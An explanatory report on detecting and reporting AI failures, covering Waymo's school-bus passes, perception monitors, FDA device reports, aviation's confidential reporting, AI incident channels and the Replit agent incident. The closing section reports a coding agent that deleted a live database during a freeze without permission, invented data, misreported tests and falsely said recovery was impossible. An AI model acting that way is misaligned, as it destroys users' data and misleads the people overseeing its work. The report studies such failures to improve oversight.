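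The government has not yet decided whether to carry out the recommendations. Beckerman, a member of parliament, proposed in June that it do so (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The interior ministry said it would respond to the recommendations together with the commission's final report, which appeared on 8 June. In October, the ministry was still informing parliament about the planning of that response (Ministerie van BZK, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

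Dutch cities have tested fraud models of their own. Rotterdam stopped using one for welfare recipients in 2021, and journalists who later obtained it found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and checked it for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted the training cases until the gap narrowed. In a live trial in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often instead, and the city abandoned the project. Because Amsterdam compared the groups during a limited trial, it learned within months that its correction did not work on new applicants.

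## Self-driving cars that passed stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much better evidence of a failure than the Dutch parents did. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and the district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles that don't. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras recorded 19 illegal passes between 19 August and 14 November 2025 by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo changed its software that November, but the passes continued. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began to examine whether the fix had been adequate.

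### The fault and the fix

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the path. The feature had been in the cars before without causing this, so the fault came from the interaction between the feature and the new predictions, as in Perrow's normal accidents.

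The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event, but the company recognised its significance only later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such passes and found the fault. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, a safety committee approved an urgent fix. The fix stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

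Waymo attributed 12 citations to this fault, but the district had counted 19 passes. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation that Waymo could match to the fault. But if any had a different cause, the fix might not have prevented similar ones.

### Passes after the fix

On 5 November, Waymo told the district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 passes had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo refused.

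Those five passes are weak evidence against the fix. The last was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so the cars may still have had the old version. Later passes are more informative. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January 2026, five more than in November. At the district's earlier rate of about 1.5 passes a week, there would have been about eight in the five or so weeks of term between 17 November and mid-January. If the fix had prevented only the 12 in 19 that Waymo attributed to the fault, there would have been about three. A count of five is about equally likely in either case, so the Austin figures alone could not show whether the fix had worked.

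One of the January passes had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

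The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, despite School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant made a mistake, but Waymo had also designed a procedure in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The NTSB later began looking into another pass, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

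The latest official finding dates from November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query reviews whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed and is still investigating what caused the later incidents.

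NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. If the total includes all 19 of the early Austin passes, at least 20 incidents must have come after the fix, many more than the five that Austin had added by January. But NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, so its count may not include all 19. The period after the fix may also be much longer than the one before it, so the fix could still have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came later.

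Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If that is right, and if cameras and police caught illegal passes as reliably as before, the cars have improved a great deal in Austin. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between April and early November, long enough for about 30 passes at the old rate. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of no passes would have been only about 5%.

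### Who could see the passes

NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus on 22 September, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The file lists no reports from Waymo, but NHTSA still thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

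Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, but it did not cover illegal passes without a crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact with a "crash partner" for incidents reportable under the order, and for video of the potential traffic violation for those that were not. The order worked as intended when a Waymo struck a child near a Californian elementary school on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later.

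Requiring reports of a short list of dangerous traffic violations would not overwhelm NHTSA with trivial cases, though requiring reports of every violation might. At the rate the Austin school district recorded, a rule covering illegal passing of stopped school buses would have brought NHTSA one or two reports a week from that city.

The district had evidence from the start of the school year but did not know it. All its buses have had cameras since 2016, and drivers of all kinds had received more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A few Waymo cars did not stand out among so many. Bus drivers had reported nothing, and district police found the passes only when they reviewed the video after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD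 school buses at least 20 times*. The district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Because Waymo owns all of its affected cars, it received all the citations for its fleet, whereas a human driver would see only their own. The citations therefore also served as error reports to the company.

Only Waymo had both data on the cars' behaviour and the list of software changes. Its safety chief said the cars met school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026), so the company could also calculate how often they failed to stop. Waymo found the fault within weeks, which counts against the thesis that failures last because organisations keep evidence from people able to act on it. After November the difficulty was repairing the fault, and Waymo kept its cars on the road at school times although it knew they had passed more stopped buses.

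The bus cameras still had one advantage over Waymo's own records, because they did not depend on the car recognising anything. If Waymo's software had recorded the assistant's answer of 12 January as fact, the log would have shown a car driving past a vehicle with no active signals. An automatic search of the logs for illegal passes would then have missed the one that the bus camera filmed. Such evidence exists only where buses have cameras. Education Week reports that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, which is reassuring only if the district had a comparable way of documenting them.

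### How a car can check itself

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes how a self-driving car can find some of its own faults by comparing the outputs of modules that describe the same surroundings. One module may recognise objects in camera images while another uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the camera module reports a bus 20 metres ahead and the lidar module reports empty road there, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can make many such comparisons and infer from the pattern which module is at fault.

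The method builds on a 1967 result by Preparata, Metze and Chien about computers that test one another. A healthy unit always tests the others correctly, while a faulty unit's results may be right or wrong. Identifying up to t faulty units with certainty takes at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t units, there could be two halves of t units each, where every unit passes the others in its own half and fails those in the other half. These results could occur whichever half was faulty.

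Three modules are therefore enough to identify one fault. Suppose that modules A, B and C each classify a vehicle ahead, which is in fact a school bus with its stop arm out:

| What goes wrong | A and B | A and C | B and C | Conclusion, assuming at most one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Match | Match | Match | All healthy |
| C is wrong | Match | Differ | Differ | C is faulty |
| B and C make the same mistake | Differ | Differ | Match | A is faulty |
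| B and C make different mistakes | Differ | Differ | Differ | The assumption is false |
| All three make the same mistake | Match | Match | Match | All healthy |

If B and C make the same mistake, the monitor flags A, the only module that is right, as faulty. A car that then ignored A would be less safe than one with no monitor. If all three make the same mistake, the monitor finds no disagreement and misses the error. With five modules, a monitor could identify two faults, but three modules that shared a mistake would outvote the other two. Extra modules help most if they fail for different reasons, which is doubtful if developers trained them on the same images.

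Antonante and colleagues extended the theory to modules with different kinds of output and to comparisons over time, which can reveal a fault if a bus appears to jump 20 metres between two camera frames. In simulations with Apollo, an open-source driving system, their monitor identified faults while adding less than five milliseconds of computing time. Comparisons over time are better at catching a module whose output flickers than one that makes the same mistake in every frame.

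Neither publicly described cause was clearly a shared error of this kind. In the autumn fault, the car was already yielding to the bus, so its software had presumably recognised it. The error came afterwards, when the software gave a supposed need to clear the way more weight than the reason for staying still. Comparing the camera's output with the lidar's would not have revealed this error. A separate check that blocked the car from moving past an extended stop arm could have prevented those passes.

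On 12 January, the car and the remote assistant were in effect two units. The car had stopped and was uncertain, the assistant was confident and wrong, and they had no third source to settle the question. A radio signal from the bus would have been a more independent source than a second assistant, who might have made the same mistake when looking at the same images.

The causes of the other later incidents are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those incidents involved a shared error. The NTSB may explain the Austin cases. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

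### The argument from low crash rates

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also told NHTSA that the autumn fault had caused no collisions and that the sensors for detecting people had kept working. These are reasons to think each pass was less dangerous than it looked on video.

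But a crash rate does not count illegal passes that end without a crash. Suppose one pass in 1,000 ends with the car hitting a child. At 1.5 passes a week over a 36-week school year, Austin would have 54 passes a year and one such collision about every 18 years. Waymo's crash record could look excellent throughout. With five times as many cars in the city, the interval would fall to less than four years. Cars spend very little of their driving time near stopped school buses, so even a serious fault in how they treat the buses hardly changes a crash rate averaged over millions of miles.

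The crash rate is more relevant to the district's demand that Waymo suspend service at school times. During a suspension, many passengers would presumably have travelled with human drivers instead, which could have led to more injuries to pedestrians, including children, if Waymo's figure is right and holds for those hours. Human drivers also commit most of Austin's school-bus violations. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses. Testing this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in December 2025, but citation counts don't provide that number for human drivers.

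Even if Waymo was right on both points, a low crash rate is a reason to keep the cars in service while the company repairs the fault, but not to tolerate it. Waymo could also have met the district's demand partway. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have routed its cars away from those streets at those times until the passes ended.

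## Injury reports about AI medical devices, and other channels for reporting errors

The federal order on automated-vehicle crashes did not cover Waymo's illegal passes, because the cars had hit nobody. American law on medical devices has a similar limit. It requires reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could lead to them, so an AI device can lose accuracy for years without causing an event that must be reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE).

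Reports from real use matter because most AI medical devices reach the market with little evidence about their effect on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

### Who must report, and what

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out different duties for the companies that make devices and the places that use them:

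| Who | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
| Hospital or nursing home | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | A serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
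| Hospital or nursing home | A malfunction that hurt nobody | Nobody, unless it chooses to | None |

Doctors' offices are not user facilities, so they have none of these duties, though doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must also keep and evaluate every complaint about a device's reliability, effectiveness or performance, but they report only those that meet the threshold in the first row to the regulator. A company may therefore have a much fuller record of small failures than the regulator does.

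The form has fields for the date and place of the event and the reporter's occupation, and space for a description. Each report is classified as a death, injury or malfunction. The regulation dates from 1995, and the system was first built for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

### What 943 reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched the database against the FDA's list of AI devices and linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year for devices of all kinds.

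Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this contradicts its own table, where the four most-reported product types together account for only 82%. The most-reported products are not necessarily the worst, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting or their customers may use them more often.

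Manufacturers and others had classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and only two as deaths. In both death reports, a relative had called to say that a user of the glucose meter had died, and neither narrative links the death to the device. One reported injury followed a false negative from software that assesses blood flow in the heart, and the company traced the error to a mistake by its own analyst. Another glucose report concerned an expired test strip. A platform that relays alarms from patients' monitors had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

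Much of the information that could help to locate a fault is missing:

| Field left empty | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts that Babic and colleagues list for the second row add up to 65%, still well above 43%. They argue that context matters more for AI, since a model that works in one hospital may fail on another's patients. But the gap between the columns may have little to do with AI, because nearly a third of the sample came from the glucose meter, a consumer product whose users sometimes refused to answer follow-up questions.

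### Why a gradual decline does not fit the form

Suppose an AI tool for reading scans misses 10% of tumours, and after the hospital replaces its scanners it misses 15%. A hospital that scans 200 patients with tumours a year would go from 20 missed tumours to 30. Nobody could tell which ten were extra, because each would look like an ordinary miss. The hospital may also learn of a miss only months later, when the patient comes back with symptoms.

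A failure that affects only one group of patients is even harder to report. If the tool misses 40% of tumours in a group that makes up 5% of patients, and 10% in everyone else, it misses 11.5% overall. The affected group has ten tumours a year at this hospital, and the tool misses four of them instead of one. The failure is the group's higher error rate, which a report about one patient's missed tumour cannot show.

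Babic and colleagues point out that one patient's outcome can't show whether software's probabilities are well calibrated. If the software gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it has not necessarily failed. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated, but only someone who looks at the whole group can tell. The definition of a reportable malfunction assumes that a person can recognise the failure in a single case, which is impossible for many AI failures.

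Some failures also go unreported because staff have stopped using the tool. If doctors find a triage program useless, they may ignore it, and few would think of that as a malfunction. Workarounds cause the same loss of evidence.

Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports in which manufacturers would disclose significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it, along with checks of its accuracy in different groups. These would suit slow failures better than injury reports do, but a manufacturer can disclose only the changes it knows about, and it often has no access to the outcomes of a hospital's patients. European device law already comes closer to what is needed. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. In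 principle, this rule would cover the extra ten tumours, but the rise could be detected only if someone had counted the first twenty.

### Press investigations and rule changes in 2026

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Of these, 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include AI failures that the people filing the reports did not recognise, but many presumably concern ordinary parts such as cables and batteries.

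The most serious case concerned TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It drew eight reports in about three years on the market before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 in the following four years, when at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

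Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate but does not prove a higher failure rate, because nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation might not have changed. Knowing how many operations used the AI features and how many used the system without them would do much to settle the question, but the reporting form collects neither number.

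Sixteen other reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one. The company's literature warns that its AI can misclassify real abnormalities, which shows how hard it is to tell a malfunction from an expected error. Interpreting such reports takes expertise, and people inside the FDA told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in early 2025.

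In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for reports about all the products it regulates, which publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. The agency planned to move device reports there by the end of May, though The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still based on the old database in August. Faster publication may help outsiders notice clusters of reports, but it does not supply reports that are missing because nobody has a duty to file them.

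Changes to the duties themselves are at an earlier stage. On 18 August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which asked among other things how to monitor them once they are in use. Patients, hospitals and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Confidential reports in aviation

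On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots. Nobody concealed the near miss, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots, who could have used it.

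The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over handling the reports, with FAA funding. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Reports are confidential. Each has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before they return the strip, and they keep no record of who sent the report. A pilot can therefore describe a mistake without an employer or the FAA learning of it.

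The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report mistakes they would otherwise keep to themselves.

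Finally, NASA cannot punish anyone and has no airline to protect, but it has enough technical knowledge to recognise a hazard. It also sends out alerts and a monthly newsletter, so people who file reports can see that somebody reads them.

The system cannot measure how often events happen. If reports of aircraft on the wrong runway double, there may be twice as many such events, a newsletter may have drawn attention to them, or pilots may fear a crackdown and want the immunity. The immunity probably also makes mistakes that break a rule overrepresented in the collection. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events. Once an analyst has returned the identification strip, nobody can contact the reporter with new questions.

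The nearest equivalent for medical AI is run by ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit. In August 2026 it opened its confidential reporting network to AI errors and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Like NASA, ECRI cannot punish anyone, but it cannot offer immunity. A doctor who acted on a wrong output may worry more about a lawsuit than about a regulator.

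A larger difference is that a pilot who has descended too low usually finds out, while hospital staff may not know that an AI tool has made an error. ECRI surveyed 124 hospital managers responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure either whether there had been errors at all or whether any had reached a patient; Pennic reports it both ways. In either case, a safe place to report would not have been enough for them. The tools respondents encountered most often were programs that write up consultations, which generally fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so MAUDE would probably have missed those errors too.

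ECRI is also trying an approach that does not depend on anyone noticing an error. In November its chief executive announced an FDA contract to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he gave no timetable, and the extended network had begun to receive reports. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on 3 December.

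### What high-reliability organisations do with near misses

Aviation's reporting system collects mostly near misses, whereas American device law does not require hospitals to report them. The research on high-reliability organisations that rivals Perrow's theory supports the aviation approach. These organisations include aircraft carriers and power grid operators. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises five traits that researchers found in them and applies those traits to AI.

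Several of these traits concern how organisations handle small failures. High-reliability organisations assume that they can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They encourage staff to report every mistake and anomaly, and they study near misses as carefully as accidents. They also spread descriptions of near misses throughout the organisation instead of sending them up a fixed path, in the hope that they reach somebody who understands them. Anyone can raise an alarm and stop operations. By contrast, Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt went up the fixed path and were not passed on beyond it.

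Near misses are valuable mainly because they are much more common than injuries. Suppose an AI tool gives a dangerous recommendation once a week and staff catch 49 out of 50, so that a patient is harmed about once a year. A rule that requires a report only after an injury would produce about one report a year, while a channel for near misses could produce about fifty, and the first might arrive within days.

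Dietterich adds that these organisations treat the absence of failure as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Taken literally, this means they could never stop looking, because both reports and their absence would be reasons to worry. The underlying research described organisations with good safety records but did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones, so it cannot show which habits made them safer. The TWA crash is better evidence for sharing near misses, because the report that would have helped existed six weeks before the crash.

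Dietterich also concludes, more radically, that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. His example is face recognition, which produced 2,451 false alarms and found 234 people with outstanding warrants in 15 deployments by the police in South Wales. Staff in a control room could check every match, but an officer wearing a body camera could not do so while facing an armed suspect.

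### New duties and routes for AI

Since 2025, legislators and researchers have created or proposed several reporting channels specifically for AI. They differ in who may report and in how serious a problem must be to qualify.

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Is its use known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to a national market surveillance authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Too new to judge |
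| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Provider, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, as above | The Act does not require publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developer or member of the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | First official summary due from January 2027 |
| Public incident databases | Anyone, to the database's editors | Harm or near-harm involving AI | Yes, entries are public |
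| Flaw reports | Outside researchers and users, to the developer | Any flaw within the company's rules | Only where companies publish figures |
| Protected disclosure | Staff, to a regulator or an internal channel | A legal breach or serious danger | Little public information |

The European reporting rule for high-risk AI systems covers more than the American rule for medical devices, because a breach of fundamental rights counts even if nobody is physically harmed. Software that decides who gets welfare benefits is on the Act's high-risk list, so discrimination by a model like the Dutch one could be reportable. The provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. These deadlines have no effect on a provider that has not looked for incidents, and the Dutch tax administration went six years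 without comparing the people its model selected with other claimants.

The AI Act makes an exception for AI in medical devices. European device law has its own reporting system, so the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's main high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028. Even on the original timetable, the reporting duty would have applied for only four months. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

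SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither the weeks of degraded answers from Claude nor GPT-4o's flattery would have come near this threshold, because the law is meant for rare disasters rather than everyday failures.

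Public databases accept smaller cases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes submissions from anyone and has logged more than a thousand incidents, most of them with press coverage. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. Both are useful for finding precedents, but they seldom include failures that no journalist has heard about.

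Outsiders who find a flaw in a model often have no good place to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies modelled on software security. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. This promise resembles the immunity given to pilots who report errors, and without it a researcher who probes a model may break the terms of service and lose their account. Finally, a coordinating body would pass reports on to other affected companies, as NASA does for airlines, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

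The main practical objection is the time it takes to read every report. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-generated submissions. A standard form with a field for a reproducible example would help, since such examples from users helped Anthropic repair Claude Code. General complaints that answers have got worse are much harder to act on, though they may arrive first.

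Staff need more protection than other people who report errors, since their employer can dismiss them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious risks. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, and the general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

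The monthly update may be the more useful part. Taylor signed her warnings about Robodebt, but nobody had a duty to answer them. However, the Californian protection covers catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, so an engineer who noticed that a chatbot was giving some users bad medical advice might not qualify.

### What a lack of reports means

A channel that receives nothing may mean that nothing has failed, or that nobody uses it. How far silence should reassure anyone depends on the share of failures that people report. If a tool fails N times and staff report each failure independently with probability r, then

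chance of no reports = (1 − r)ᴺ.

Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that a tool is sound and never fails, or that it is faulty and fails 20 times a year. Then a year passes without a report:

| Share of failures that staff report | Chance of a silent year if the tool is faulty | Probability that it is faulty, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

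At a reporting rate of 1%, the silent year has told the hospital almost nothing. At 20%, it has nearly settled the question.

Real data on AI devices look more like the top of this table. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Only 14 of the 43 had any report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in the 18 European countries the study covered. Of the 52 devices with a MAUDE report, 27% had a recall, so a report was a real warning sign. Of the 851 without one, 3.4% had a recall, compared with 4.8% of all the devices, so learning that a device had no reports would have changed its estimated chance of a recall very little.

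These percentages are rough. Ren and colleagues matched reports by device and company names, a method that can miss some. A report may also have come after the recall or concerned a different problem, and some recalls involve faults that would never have required a report.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between countries. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) found that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that smooth administration absorbs failures before the public sees them. But capable governments may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

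An organisation can measure its reporting rate by planting errors and counting how many staff report. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of ordinary luggage and recording how many the screeners catch. A hospital could put 40 wrong AI outputs into simulated patient records. If staff reported six, the reporting rate would be 15%, and twelve reports of real errors over the same period would suggest about 80 real errors. With only 40 test errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%, which would put the number of real errors between about 40 and 170, but even this wide range is much better than assuming that there were only twelve.

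The estimate holds only if the test errors are about as noticeable as the real ones. Test errors that were too obvious would make the channel look better than it is, and staff who knew about the test would be unusually alert. If a hospital used live records instead, someone would have to be ready to correct each false output before anyone acted on it. The test also covers only the errors its designers thought of.

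The FDA's existing MedSun programme would be a suitable place to try this. More than 300 clinical facilities send it reports through a secure system, according to the agency's August newsletter (FDA, 2026). Because the agency knows which sites belong, it could run the same test at each of them and find out where a lack of reports reflects a lack of problems.

A company can also use past failures to measure how often users report faults, which puts no one at risk. Once it has traced a fault, it can often work out which users were affected and count how many of them complained. If 10,000 people received bad answers and 30 reported them, the reporting rate was 0.3%. Three complaints about another, equally noticeable fault would then suggest that it affected about a thousand people.

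## AI agents whose failed tasks look finished

Reporting channels work only if somebody notices an error. People who hand a task to an AI agent may learn the outcome only from the agent's report, which can be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had forbidden any changes. The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, but a standard feature of the product recovered the data.

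### The Replit incident

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was building an app by describing it to the agent in plain language. Most of what the public knows comes from his posts and screenshots, and from replies by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. They give this sequence:

1. On 17 July, a week into the work, Lemkin was delighted with the product. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automated check of a small piece of code), according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). One report falsely stated that almost all systems were working, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds.
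2. Lemkin then found the database empty. The agent had run a database command without permission, during a freeze on all changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.
3. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. It also wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, could not help because it had destroyed every version of the database.
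4. Lemkin found that this was wrong. "The rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.
5. On 20 July Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reports.

Lemkin could have checked the agent's statements without its help. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. Neon, whose database technology the feature uses, had advertised that Replit saved both code and data at each checkpoint. Lemkin could also have found the underlying danger before anything went wrong by adding an invented record in the preview version and looking for it in the live app. This would have shown him that both used the same database, a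 possibility SaaStr admits nobody there had considered.

Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent. This is a weaker check than reading the manual, because a model may also abandon a correct answer when challenged.

The agent's confession is also weak evidence. People could check the database to confirm the deletion, but they had no way to confirm that the agent had panicked. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a language model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its output. SaaStr describes the false claim about recovery as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim may have been a confident guess.

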